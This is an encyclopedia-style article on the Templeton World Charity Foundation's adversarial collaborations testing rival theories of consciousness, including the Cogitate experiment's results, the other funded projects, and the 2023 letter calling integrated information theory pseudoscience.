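# The Templeton World Charity Foundation's adversarial collaborations on consciousness

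## The funding initiative and how its collaborations are set up

Accelerating Research on Consciousness (ARC) is a funding initiative of the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a nonprofit known mainly for supporting research where science meets religion. Since 2019, ARC has funded five large projects on consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as what it is like to see a face or hear a tone. In each project, scientists who hold rival theories agree on tests in advance and say which results would count against their own theories. The results of the best-known project, Cogitate, were announced in 2023 and set off a public quarrel, which included a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience.

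ARC is a response to the large number of competing theories of consciousness. Neuroscientists have studied consciousness in earnest for about three decades, and Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) counted more than 20 theories that researchers still took seriously. One problem is that theories are mostly tested by their supporters. A brief review in *Comparing theories of consciousness* covered a decade of papers on two of the most widely supported theories and found that 93% discussed one without mentioning the other. In *'Outlandish' competition seeks the brain's source of consciousness* (Reardon, 2019), Christof Koch, then president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, compared the theories to vampires because "they're very difficult to slay." The Templeton World Charity Foundation says in *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*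 that it hopes to reduce the number of theories, though it does not expect to solve every mystery of consciousness.

The initiative uses adversarial collaborations, studies that holders of rival views design together, agreeing beforehand which results would count against each view. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman devised the format. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, Kahneman warned the Cogitate team that even a decisive result would probably change nobody's mind. The teams also preregister their studies, publishing their predictions, methods and pass or fail criteria before anyone knows the results. Otherwise, a theorist could look at the data before deciding what the theory had predicted.

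### The theories

Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed integrated information theory (IIT), and Koch later joined him. Tononi starts with features that he takes every experience to have (it exists for the one who has it, and it is structured, specific, unified and bounded) and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. He concludes that consciousness is a system's power to affect itself as a whole. Phi (Φ) measures how far that power exceeds that of the system's parts. If a network splits into pieces that do not influence one another, its phi is low however many pieces it has. Nobody can currently calculate phi for anything as complex as a human brain, but IIT's proponents expect it to be high in the posterior cortex, the back of the brain's outer layer, where neurons connect in a grid.

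Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) starts from what the brain does. Bernard Baars first developed the workspace idea, and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France is now its leading advocate. According to the theory, specialised systems do much of the brain's processing unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that broadcasts it across the brain, so that many of those systems can use it at once. The workspace has little room, so one item has to leave before the next can enter. When an item enters, there is a brief surge of activity, called ignition, roughly 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. GNWT holds that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is necessary for the broadcast.

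ARC also includes three other families of theory. First-order theories hold that a sensory representation of the right kind is enough for conscious perception. Higher-order theories hold that the brain must also monitor or re-represent that representation. Predictive processing theories hold that we perceive the brain's best guess about the world, which it reaches by balancing its predictions against sensory input.

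Interpreting the results requires separating a theory's core from its biological implementation. The core is a general mathematical or computational claim, and the implementation is a claim about which brain areas produce consciousness. IIT's core claim is that consciousness is irreducible causal power, while GNWT's is that it is global broadcast. Brain recordings test the claims about brain areas directly but the core claims only indirectly. Hakwan Lau, a rival higher-order theorist, complained in Quanta Magazine's *Neuroscience Readies for a Showdown Over Consciousness Ideas* (2019) that the brain location IIT's advocates favour does not necessarily follow from IIT. Tononi's wording in the same article gives Lau some support, since Tononi was "willing to bet" that the back of the brain mostly has the wiring for high phi and much of the front does not. If Tononi was wrong, IIT's claim about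 brain areas would have to change, but its mathematics could stay the same.

### The money

The foundation has given two figures for ARC as a whole. An earlier version of the Templeton World Charity Foundation's list of workshops describes a $20 million commitment to as many as five large projects; a later version says $30 million. The individual grants fit the lower figure better. Cogitate was to cost $5 million, as Reardon reported. The foundation's grant database has exact sums for the other four:

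- $3,230,000 for *An Adversarial Collaboration to Test Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories*;
- $3,499,941 for a study of monkeys and mice, *Testing Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*;
- $3,854,199 for INTREPID, or *Adversarial collaboration to test contrasting predictions from Integrated Information Theory* and predictive processing;
- $3,464,328 for *Empirical tests of higher-order theories of consciousness (HOTTEST)*, which now goes by the name ETHOS.

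Together with Cogitate these come to just over $19 million. Two small grants, described below, add about $370,000. That leaves more than $10 million of the larger commitment without a matching grant. The exact award to Cogitate could not be found ($5 million is a round number), nor could the amount of the pilot grant that preceded INTREPID. Sources also sometimes disagree. The University of Amsterdam's *Grant pits major theories of consciousness against each other* (2022) puts INTREPID at $3.6 million, about $250,000 less than the database figure.

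### From workshop to data

Dawid Potgieter, then an officer at the foundation, designed ARC in 2018 and managed it until July 2022. ARC brings rival camps together before there is any proposal to fund. In ordinary grant-making, as Potgieter (2021) describes it in a set of slides, a funder issues a call for proposals, each camp does its own research and publishes its own paper, and the criticism comes afterwards.

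The process begins with a workshop, where participants look for an experiment on which the theories make incompatible predictions. The foundation invites a proposal only if they find one. In March 2018, fourteen people met at the Allen Institute, with Koch as host, including Tononi, Dehaene, Lau, Potgieter and the philosopher David Chalmers. Two of the projects ran a pilot before winning their main grant. The pilot for the animal study, *Pilot Study for Testing Global Neuronal Workspace (GNW) and Integrated Information (IIT) theories*, cost $230,000.

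Before the experiments start, the leaders of each theory confirm that the predictions fairly represent their views, and the team preregisters the predictions. INTREPID's theorists may not change a prediction once an experiment has started. Potgieter told Quanta Magazine that Cogitate would get a leading journal to commit to publishing the outcome, whatever it was.

Laboratories with no stake in the theories are then supposed to collect the data. Tononi and Dehaene agreed neither to collect nor to interpret Cogitate's data, and the two directors of ETHOS, who contribute theories of their own, have also left others to run its experiments. The separation is less strict elsewhere. Jakob Hohwy of Monash University, whose laboratory runs INTREPID's test of one predictive processing theory, speaks of making "our own predictions" on behalf of such theories. The monkey recordings take place at Tononi's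 university, though in a different department. Preregistration limits how much a sympathetic laboratory could bias the results, and so does the last stage, in which a second laboratory repeats the experiment and the team makes its data and analysis code public.

The foundation's list records six workshops.

| Host and date | Theories | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, March 2018 | IIT, GNWT, higher-order theory | Grant in May 2019 for Cogitate (IIT against GNWT) |
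| Allen Institute, October 2019 | IIT, GNWT, in animals | Grant in December 2021 for the monkey and mouse study |
| New York University, October 2019 | First-order and higher-order theories | Grant in November 2020 |
| University of Arizona, January 2020 | Orchestrated objective reduction, IIT | No suitable experiment, no grant |
| University of Amsterdam, May 2020 | IIT, two predictive processing theories | Grant in March 2021 for INTREPID |
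| University College London, May and August 2021 | Four higher-order theories | Grant in December 2023 for ETHOS |

The Arizona failure involved Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory that consciousness arises from quantum events inside neurons. The March 2021 date for INTREPID is doubtful. The consortium said it had not yet applied for the full grant in mid-2021, and the database lists the grant as starting in March 2022, so the earlier date may be the pilot's.

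IIT is a party to three of the five funded projects and took part in four of the six workshops, so ARC will yield far more evidence about IIT than about any of its rivals. Most of the 20 or so theories are not included. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) objects that each project takes years, costs millions and handles only a few theories, and that theorists may respond to a bad result by revising the theory, as scientists ordinarily do. Twenty theories make 190 possible pairs, and ARC has paid more than $3 million per project. The objection is somewhat weaker because theories share predictions. A finding about the prefrontal cortex, for instance, bears on higher-order theories as well as on GNWT, regardless of which theories the experiment was designed to test.

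Potgieter concedes much of this. In response to the question "What goes wrong?", one of the 2021 slides lists that the method suits a limited range of methodologies, demands a substantial commitment and can only falsify hypotheses. Passing a test therefore does not confirm a theory. In *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, written to answer requests for information about the grant-making, Potgieter (2024) sees "ample scope for improvement" in the process and does not expect any single experiment to explain consciousness.

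### First-order and higher-order theories

None of the four projects other than Cogitate has yet reported a result that decides between its theories. The project testing first-order against higher-order theories has come closest. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) describes its two experiments. One concerns the edge of the visual field, where people seem to see more colour than the sensory signal there would support. If they really do, something beyond the sensory representation may be supplying the extra colour, which would favour higher-order theories. The other uses change blindness, the failure to notice an obvious change in a scene, to try to separate conscious experience from activity in the prefrontal cortex. Separating the two would count against higher-order theories.

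By February 2025 the colour experiment had early behavioural results that its director, Biyu He of New York University, called weak support for the higher-order side. The philosopher Ned Block, a first-order theorist who co-leads the project, accepted that the extra colour is real. The format is meant to get partisans to report findings that favour the other side, though this finding is slight. Biyu He expected the strongest evidence to come from brain imaging, which was still unfinished, and hoped the teams would complete both experiments that year.

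ETHOS tests higher-order theories against one another. These theories disagree about how much content the higher-order state, which does the monitoring, contains. On a "sparse" theory, the visual system represents the redness and roundness of an apple, and the higher-order state only marks that representation as reliable. On a "rich" theory, the higher-order state repeats all of the content, and on some versions it can be wrong, so a person might consciously see green while the visual system signals red. In one planned experiment, researchers will use hypnotic suggestion to make a red apple look green and then look for where the change appears in the brain. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025), the team meant to finish its designs by July 2025. The grant runs until September 2028, and there are no results yet.

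### INTREPID and the blind spot

INTREPID tests IIT against two predictive processing theories. According to active inference, which derives from the work of Karl Friston of University College London, consciousness requires sampling the world, for example by moving the eyes or shifting attention. In neurorepresentationalism, the theory of Cyriel Pennartz in Amsterdam, the brain's predictions about its sensory input are enough, even without action. The project has three main experiments. In one, researchers silence neurons in mice to find out whether inactive cells can contribute to experience, as IIT implies. Another compares active with passive viewing of images that fade from awareness. The third concerns the experience of space.

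*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes part of that last experiment. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. With the other eye shut, the patch of visual cortex that represents this region receives no direct input, only signals from neighbouring and higher areas. According to IIT, the experience of space depends on the causal structure of this grid-like cortex. That structure is different at the blind spot, so space should feel different there, and there may seem to be less of it because less cortex serves the region. Two dots on either side of the blind spot should then look closer together than the same two dots elsewhere. Active inference predicts more variable judgements but no such distortion. Neurorepresentationalism predicts either no distortion or a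 modest shrinkage.

The experimenters first map each participant's blind spot by moving a small patch outwards until it vanishes. Red and green glasses let them show a stimulus to one eye at a time. In the distance task, the participant sees two pairs of dots, one shortly after the other, and says which pair is closer together. One pair keeps a fixed separation and may or may not straddle the blind spot. The other pair never straddles it, and its separation changes by half a degree of visual angle after each answer to find the point where the two look equal. If that point shifts when the dots straddle the blind spot, space there is distorted, whereas if the answers only become less consistent, precision has dropped. As a control, participants make the same judgements with the other eye, which has no blind spot in that position. In two further tasks, they judge the size of circles and the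 curvature of a moving dot's path. Each task has 32 participants, with laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto working in parallel.

Earlier studies of distance across the blind spot, which tested other hypotheses, found little or no distortion. Because past evidence gives little support to IIT's prediction, a clear shrinkage would be impressive. A null result would count less against the theory than it might seem to, because its proponents hold the prediction with only medium confidence and the prediction depends on the assumption that spatial experience arises in this stretch of visual cortex.

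Confidence ratings have little use in a pass-or-fail test but a natural place in a Bayesian one. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, proposed running such contests as a gradual accumulation of evidence, and Hohwy and Friston both belong to INTREPID. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. For theories A and B and data D,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

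The odds on theory A against theory B after an experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under A than under B. Suppose the distance task gave results three times as probable under active inference as under IIT, and the circle task gave results four times as probable. If the two tasks are independent, the odds shift twelvefold towards active inference, although neither result would have settled much alone. A theory also gains less support from a result if it allowed for other results. Neurorepresentationalism allows for two outcomes and divides its probability between them, so if the experimenters find no distortion, active inference should gain more than neurorepresentationalism does. To apply the rule, a team must know what results to expect under each theory, and Abbatecola and colleagues have simulated the results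 that each of the three predicts.

The protocol appeared in January 2026, while data collection was still in progress. A companion paper, *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, extends the question to people with blind areas caused by damage to the visual cortex. INTREPID has published side studies but no conclusion about its three theories.

### Monkeys and mice

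The animal project repeats Cogitate's test of IIT against GNWT, but it can record from individual neurons and interfere with them, which human studies can rarely do. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Macaques look at faces and objects, while mice see striped patterns or hear tones. The animals respond only to a target, the monkeys with an eye movement and the mice with a lick. The analysis concentrates on the stimuli they can ignore, so that activity linked to responding is not mistaken for activity linked to perceiving. Most stimuli last half a second or a second and a half. Fine probes record from two prefrontal areas, one parietal area and two sensory areas at once.

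The main analysis uses a program to decode which stimulus the animal is perceiving from its neural activity. GNWT passes the location test if decoding beats chance in both the prefrontal and the parietal cortex when the stimulus appears. IIT passes if the posterior areas carry more information than the prefrontal cortex. For timing, GNWT predicts a signal at onset, whereas IIT predicts one that stays stable in posterior areas for as long as the stimulus lasts. For connections, GNWT predicts synchrony between the front and back of the brain, and IIT predicts sustained synchrony within the sensory areas. The team keeps collecting data until the Bayes factor reaches ten.

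On some trials the experimenters also disrupt the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in monkeys and light that silences neurons in mice. GNWT passes if this changes what the program can decode from the parietal cortex in monkeys and reduces it in mice. IIT passes if decoding from the posterior areas stays above chance. Both theories would therefore pass if decoding accuracy dropped from 80% to 65% where chance is 50%. Several of the other tests also allow both theories to pass.

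The animals also cannot report what they experience, so Gibbons and colleagues assume that they consciously perceive stimuli this strong and this long. The monkey experiments include a check that Cogitate lacked. Some images last a fiftieth of a second, and on some of those trials a scrambled face follows immediately, which can keep the image out of awareness. In its grant entry, the foundation anticipated "definitive evidence" for one theory over the other, but Gibbons and colleagues say they will not treat their results as definitive proof for or against any theory. Their protocol, published in February 2026, contains no results. By then, the foundation had moved the end of the grant from November 2024 to September 2026.

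### Studying the collaborations themselves

The foundation also gave $139,692 to a team of sociologists led by Aaron Panofsky at the University of California for a *Study of the Formation, Practice, and Effect of Adversarial Collaboration*. The team was to use interviews, observation and documents to trace how scientists turn a long-standing theoretical dispute into a workable experiment. After the projects finished, it would interview researchers outside ARC to learn whether the results had affected the field. The grant ended in August 2022, ten months before Cogitate announced the first results from any of the projects, which would have made these later interviews difficult to complete during the grant. The foundation's entry for the grant lists no findings.

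## The Cogitate experiment and the dispute over its results

Cogitate tested IIT against GNWT by recording brain activity while people looked at images they could plainly see. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, neuroscientists from outside both camps, led the project. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the main results in *Nature* in April 2025, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They found that each theory had made some correct predictions and had failed on others that were central to it.

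### What people saw and what the laboratories measured

The experimenters recruited 256 people and showed them faces, objects, letters and false fonts (invented characters that look like letters). Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, left or right. Before each block of trials, participants learned which two images to watch for. When these were a face and an object, the other faces and objects were relevant to the task, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks, participants watched for a letter and a false font, so faces and objects were irrelevant. On many trials, people therefore saw a face without having to decide anything about it. This matters for testing GNWT because the prefrontal cortex is also active when people make decisions and report them. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed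 that people were conscious of the irrelevant images too.

*An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) describes how the team used three recording methods, each on a different group of people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, 120 people) tracks blood oxygen across the whole brain in fine detail, but blood flow lags seconds behind the neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG, 102 people) picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It follows activity by the millisecond, but researchers have to estimate where a signal came from, and activity at the back of the brain can leak into the estimate for the front. The remaining 34 people were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Electrodes locate and time activity precisely, but they cover only the spots that the patient's doctors needed to monitor.

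After discarding poor recordings, the team tuned its analysis on a third of the fMRI and MEG data, preregistered the tuned methods, and then ran them on the other two thirds (73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG). The electrode data were too scarce to split, which is a weakness because several of the most important results come from them.

One of Cogitate's theory proponents also headed a site that collected data. The ARC-COGITATE consortium's paper *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* lists Melanie Boly as an IIT proponent, alongside Tononi and Koch, and as head of the Wisconsin site, one of three that recorded from patients. Boly also advised on methods, but other people analysed the recordings.

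### The three predictions

*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out five predictions and two experiments. The Nature paper focuses on three of the predictions and covers only the first experiment.

| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read the content of experience? | Best in the posterior cortex, and prefrontal data add nothing | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
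| How does the brain maintain it? | Posterior activity lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal ignition when the image appears and again when it disappears |
| Which areas synchronise? | Face or object areas with early visual areas, throughout | Face or object areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

To answer the first question, the team trained a decoding program like the one in the animal project. In the main version, the team trained the program to tell faces from objects when they were irrelevant to the task and tested it when they were relevant, or the reverse, so it could not succeed by detecting the task. GNWT would fail unless the program could decode both category and orientation from the prefrontal cortex. IIT's proponents did not consider this test critical for their theory, because IIT is about the information a system has for itself, not the information an outsider can extract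 from it.

The second and third tests were critical for both theories. In the second, IIT required both activity and information to last in the posterior cortex, for at least one feature of the image. The main measure for GNWT was activity, because the reappearance of specific content when the image disappears is hard to detect. In the third, IIT would fail if there was no sustained synchrony within the posterior cortex, and GNWT would fail if there was no brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after the image appeared.

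### A face on the screen for 1.5 seconds

If a face appears for 1.5 seconds while a participant is watching for a letter, GNWT predicts a surge of activity, called ignition, in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears, as it enters the workspace. The workspace then has nothing new to broadcast, so activity returns to baseline. While activity is at baseline, the brain stores the information through temporary changes in the strength of the connections between neurons. When the face disappears, the stored information is out of date, and a second ignition should update it between 1.8 and 2.0 seconds after the face first appeared. On this view, an experience can feel continuous even though the brain activity behind it comes in bursts.

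IIT does not allow for this. It identifies an experience with a causal structure in the brain, so the structure has to last as long as the experience does. Neurons in the posterior cortex should stay active until the face disappears.

In posterior cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that tracked how long the image lasted. Twelve, mostly over early visual areas, did so for every kind of image, and the other 13 did so only for particular categories, mostly faces. Only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes fitted IIT's prediction, and most of the rest registered a short burst when the face appeared. In a second analysis, the overall patterns of activity for faces and objects stayed distinct for as long as the image was shown, which was enough for IIT to pass.

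In prefrontal cortex, 99 of 655 electrodes registered a burst at the onset of any image, and another 24 did so only for particular categories. None of the 655 showed the predicted combination of an onset and an offset response. The method could detect this combination, because it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. A looser search, which the team had not planned, found a single prefrontal electrode with both responses, but they came about 0.15 seconds after each event, earlier than GNWT predicts.

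For a second and a half, the participant sees a particular face turned in a particular direction. In posterior cortex, information about the direction faded after half a second, and a sustained signal distinguished one object from another, but not one face from another. IIT passed because the criteria required only one lasting feature, but its proponents still have to explain how the other features stay in experience. The prefrontal electrodes picked up no information about identity or direction at any point. The MEG recordings did not clearly support either theory's account of timing, so IIT's pass depends on the patient data alone.

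### Content and connections

Face-object decoding worked in both regions. Accuracy was above 95% with the posterior electrodes and about 70% with the prefrontal ones, where chance was 50%. With fMRI, it was about 75% in posterior regions and 60% in prefrontal ones. The prefrontal signal lasted only from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, but it appeared even when the images were irrelevant to the task. That is a success for GNWT, since critics have long suspected that prefrontal activity reflects the task rather than the experience.

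The program identified face orientation with about 95% accuracy from posterior electrodes once the team averaged trials together, compared with 33% by chance, but could not reliably identify it from prefrontal electrodes. With MEG, accuracy was 75% for the posterior cortex and 35% for the prefrontal cortex, and leakage could account for the small prefrontal effect. Ferrante and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors of between 5 and 9 in favour of the prefrontal electrodes containing no information about face orientation.

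Adding prefrontal data to posterior data did not improve decoding. IIT's proponents had predicted this, but the result does not count against GNWT, because in that theory the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information that other areas already have.

The results of the synchrony test did not match either theory's predictions. The preregistered measure shows whether the rhythms in two areas keep a constant relation to each other. Face and object areas synchronised with early visual areas, but only for at most the first three quarters of a second, and at lower frequencies than IIT predicts. Most of this effect came from both areas responding to the image at the same time. The prefrontal electrodes showed no content-specific synchrony in the window GNWT had specified.

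The team then tried a measure it had not preregistered, of whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. The prefrontal electrodes were linked to both face and object areas within GNWT's window, while the links to early visual areas were brief, contrary to IIT. The result favours GNWT, but it deserves less weight than a preregistered one because the team turned to this measure after the planned one had supported neither theory. fMRI gave partial support. The face area was connected with both early visual and prefrontal regions, as both theories would expect, but the object area showed no connection with either.

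### The announcement and the bet

The consortium presented these findings at a conference in New York in June 2023, and at the same time posted a preprint and submitted it to Nature. The programme included a public event looking back on 25 years of consciousness research. In 1998 Koch had bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded at the event. It would have been hard for him to claim victory while two leading theories still differed on which part of the brain mattered.

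Conceding the bet did not mean giving up IIT. *'Adversarial' search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (Bownds, 2023) quotes an assessment from that summer that the results supported IIT's claim that "posterior cortical areas are sufficient for consciousness" and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor broadcasting is necessary. Advocates of the prefrontal view attributed the results to the limitations of a first round. Nautilus' *Finding the neural correlates to consciousness is still a good bet* was more detached, concluding that IIT had arguably done slightly better but that nobody reasonable could call GNWT disproved.

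The verdict hardly changed in nearly two years of peer review. The abstract of the preprint, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2023), lists the same failures as the Nature abstract in almost the same words. In the preprint the results "confirm" some predictions of each theory, whereas in Nature they only "align with" them, which fits the consortium's view that failed predictions are more informative than successful ones. The Nature version also replaces a remark about how hard it is to change people's minds with a warning that the results challenge other theories too. For example, higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience have the same trouble with orientation as GNWT.

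Consortium member Rony Hirschhorn told Middlebrooks that "both theories have some homework to do" (*Oscar Ferrante, Rony Hirschhorn and Alex Lepauvre discuss putting integrated information*, 2025). According to Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness*, Kahneman thought such projects could be worthwhile even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because everyone else might.

### IIT's missing synchrony

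Tononi, Koch and Boly accept that the experiment did not confirm their synchrony prediction. In a reply published with the Nature paper, they mostly attribute this to the recordings. Only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the comparison for faces used data from just four patients. They also object that the team relaxed its preregistered rule for choosing electrodes, which would have admitted only those with sustained activity.

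The consortium replies that the stricter rule gave similar results and that fMRI and MEG were meant to make up for gaps in electrode coverage. The first point is convincing, but the second is only partly so. fMRI is too slow to show whether synchrony lasts for a second, which leaves only MEG to fill the gaps. MEG also found no sustained synchrony in the predicted frequency range, but the IIT group objects that the analysis mixed active areas with deactivated ones. For the electrodes, the Bayes factors in favour of no synchrony ranged from 1.15 to 4.9, and values at the low end are almost no evidence either way. IIT did fail a test its proponents had called critical, but that test had the sparsest data.

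The group also suggests that the relevant synchrony is in a lower frequency range, where the experiment did find some. But that synchrony was brief, and the suggestion came after the results. Its more interesting suggestion is that small eye movements could have broken up both the synchrony and the information about orientation, even if the experience stayed the same. These movements became more common after the first half second, and each one shifts the image to different neurons in the early visual areas. The consortium recorded eye movements and has released its data, so researchers could look for more stable signals on trials where participants kept their eyes still. The monkey recordings that Gibbons and colleagues describe should also help, because the experimenters choose where to put the probes.

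### GNWT's missing second ignition

Poor electrode coverage cannot account for GNWT's failed prediction in the same way. Hundreds of electrodes covered the prefrontal cortex, many of them registered a strong response when the image appeared, and the same analysis found responses elsewhere in the brain when it disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues consider the absence of a second ignition especially surprising because the change from an image to a blank screen clearly changes what a person experiences.

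GNWT could be defended by pointing to the protocol, in which Melloni and colleagues expected an offset ignition only if the person consciously detected the offset. Participants had no reason to care when an image disappeared, and according to GNWT other thoughts can occupy the workspace while a picture stays the same, so they may often have failed to notice. However, it is hard to believe that people regularly missed the disappearance of a high-contrast image from the centre of their vision, and the experimenters did not ask them whether they had noticed it.

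A published defence of the theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, instead emphasises that ignition followed the onset of an image, whatever the image's duration and whether or not it mattered to the task. This is correct, and it is evidence for GNWT that headlines about a draw tended to obscure. But the defence gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, when the preregistered window was 300 to 500, and the synchrony it cites between frontal and sensory areas depends heavily on the exploratory measure. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) still list ignition first among the well-established signatures of conscious access.

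GNWT has more room to explain the orientation result. The consortium suggests that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only abstract content, such as categories. That would be a major concession, because people plainly experience orientation too, and they would then be conscious of something that had not been broadcast. Alternatively, prefrontal neurons may carry the detail in a code too fine for these electrodes, each of which picks up the activity of many cells. In lecture slides from February, Dehaene (2026) points to single-neuron recordings from monkeys that were shown motion they could see as going either up or down. Prefrontal neurons tracked which direction the monkeys saw, even though the monkeys did not have to report anything. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they had no single-neuron recordings. Because of this kind of problem, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues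 that the more important lesson of Cogitate concerns the measurements rather than the theories.

### What visible images can test

Everyone in the experiment saw every image clearly. Some critics object that the recordings may therefore have tracked the stimulus and not the experience of it. GNWT's defenders complain that their theory is mainly about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, which the experiment could not examine.

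Ferrante and colleagues reply that they were trying to refute the theories, not to locate consciousness. If a mechanism is necessary for seeing, it has to be present whenever someone sees, and its absence is hard to explain when the image is strong and fully attended. This is a good reason to count failed predictions against the theories, but not to count successful ones in their favour. Posterior activity might last as long as an image whether or not anyone is aware of the image, so its duration cannot show that the posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness. The experiment also cannot show that the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary, because that region responded when the images appeared. To show that it is unnecessary, researchers would have to disrupt it and find that people still see.

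The pass criteria further weaken the evidence from the successes. Ferrante and colleagues call their approach lenient because a theory usually needed only one feature to avoid failure. IIT passed the duration test on the basis of under 4% of posterior electrodes, even though information about orientation did not last. Failing a lenient test is stronger evidence against a theory than failing a strict one. The consortium wants a formal way to combine results of different strength, and INTREPID's Bayesian approach is meant to provide it.

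It is also unclear which brain regions IIT ties to consciousness. Lau, who helped conceive the experiments and later reviewed the paper for Nature, wrote an open review of the preprint, titled "Where is the 'posterior hot zone'?" IIT's extended list of regions included the inferior frontal sulcus, which is at the front of the brain, and the team left that region out of the prefrontal set when testing whether prefrontal data improved decoding. Tononi, Koch and Boly add that any prefrontal area with the right grid-like wiring could contribute to consciousness. Both camps helped choose the regions beforehand, so nobody could change them to suit the results of this experiment. But finding conscious content in the frontal lobe is weaker evidence against IIT if the theory can include parts of that lobe.

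Cogitate's second experiment addresses the lack of unseen images. It places demands on people's attention so that they miss some stimuli that are physically as strong as the ones they see. Unlike the first experiment, it can also test how brain activity just before a stimulus affects whether people see it. GNWT predicts that high activity in prefrontal and parietal areas will make people more likely to miss the stimulus, because the workspace is already occupied. IIT predicts that the state of the posterior cortex matters instead, and that higher excitability there will make people more likely to see it. The University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* (2025) reports that the consortium was analysing the data from the second experiment when the first results appeared in Nature.

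## The letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience

On 15 September 2023, less than three months after the New York announcement, 124 scholars posted an open letter titled *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience*. It caused an uproar among consciousness researchers, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. Lau drafted the letter with Megan Peters of the University of California, Irvine, and a small group that included the neuroscientists Stephen Fleming, Joseph LeDoux, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen and the philosopher Matthias Michel. The signatories included the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

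The signatories first complained that journalists had heard Cogitate's results before the preprint was available, and that Nature, Science and other outlets had presented IIT as a leading theory that had passed empirical tests. Peters was in the audience in New York, where the presenters showed successful predictions in green and failed ones in red, and IIT had more green. She told the science journalist Snaprud, in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*, that the evening felt like a horse race.

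The complaint about timing is fairly minor, because the consortium posted its preprint at about the same time. The complaint about coverage is partly right. Some articles did describe winners and losers, as Chalmers, who helped organise the evening, later acknowledged to Snaprud. But the day after the letter appeared, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* disputed the signatories' account of the coverage. Its author, Erik Hoel, is a neuroscientist who took his doctorate under Tononi. The philosopher Tim Bayne, himself a critic of IIT, defended calling it a "leading" theory in The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*, citing a survey of researchers from 2018 and 2019. IIT is leading in the sense that many researchers take it seriously, but readers of a news story could easily take the word to mean that the theory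 has strong evidence behind it, which it does not.

### The argument

The case against IIT itself has four steps:

1. Cogitate tested predictions that do not follow logically from IIT's core.
2. The core implies that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, possibly more so than a human being.
3. Nobody can test claims like that.
4. The label "pseudoscience" should therefore apply until researchers can test the theory as a whole, and not only parts of it that other theories share.

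The signatories had different reasons for signing, and they did not say that IIT lacks intellectual merit. PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter*, written from a signatory's side, says there were probably 124 different motivations. It puts first a concern about how some of IIT's proponents describe the theory in the popular press.

### An inactive grid of logic gates

A logic gate is a simple switch whose output depends on its inputs. IIT has the seemingly odd implication that a board of such switches could have experiences even when all of them are off. This is because phi measures how the parts of a system *would* affect one another, whether or not they are currently active.

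Take two gates, A and B, each of which copies the other's state at every tick of a clock. Both are off, so both stay off, and the pair computes nothing. Yet each is keeping the other off. With the wires intact, the probability that both will be off at the next tick is 1. If we cut the wire into A and feed it coin flips instead, the probability drops to 1/2. In simplified form, IIT measures the difference that this cut makes as

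$$1\times\log_2\frac{1}{1/2}=1\text{ bit}.$$

The full calculation covers causes as well as effects and looks for the cut that makes the least difference. If even that cut makes a difference, the system is more than the sum of its parts. If the wire from B to A is permanently removed, A still affects B but B no longer affects A. A cut from B to A then makes no difference, so phi is zero. According to IIT, this chain therefore has no consciousness even when A is sending many signals, while the original loop has some even when idle.

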